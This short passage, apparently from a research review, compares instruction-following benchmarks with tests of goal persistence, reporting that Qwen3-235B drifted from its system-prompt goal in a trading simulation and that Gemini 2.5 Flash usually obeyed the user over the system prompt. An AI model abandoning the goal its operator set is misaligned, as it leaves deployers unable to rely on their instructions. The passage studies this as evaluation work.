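Results on instruction following are a poor substitute for tests of goal persistence. Menon and colleagues gave models a goal in the system prompt and a contradictory one in the user's message. Qwen3-235B was among the best at following the system prompt, yet it drifted readily from its goal in the trading simulation. Some models that resisted drift better, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, usually obeyed the user over the system prompt. So although Badkur and Dak found that instruction following survives noise well, goal persistence may not.
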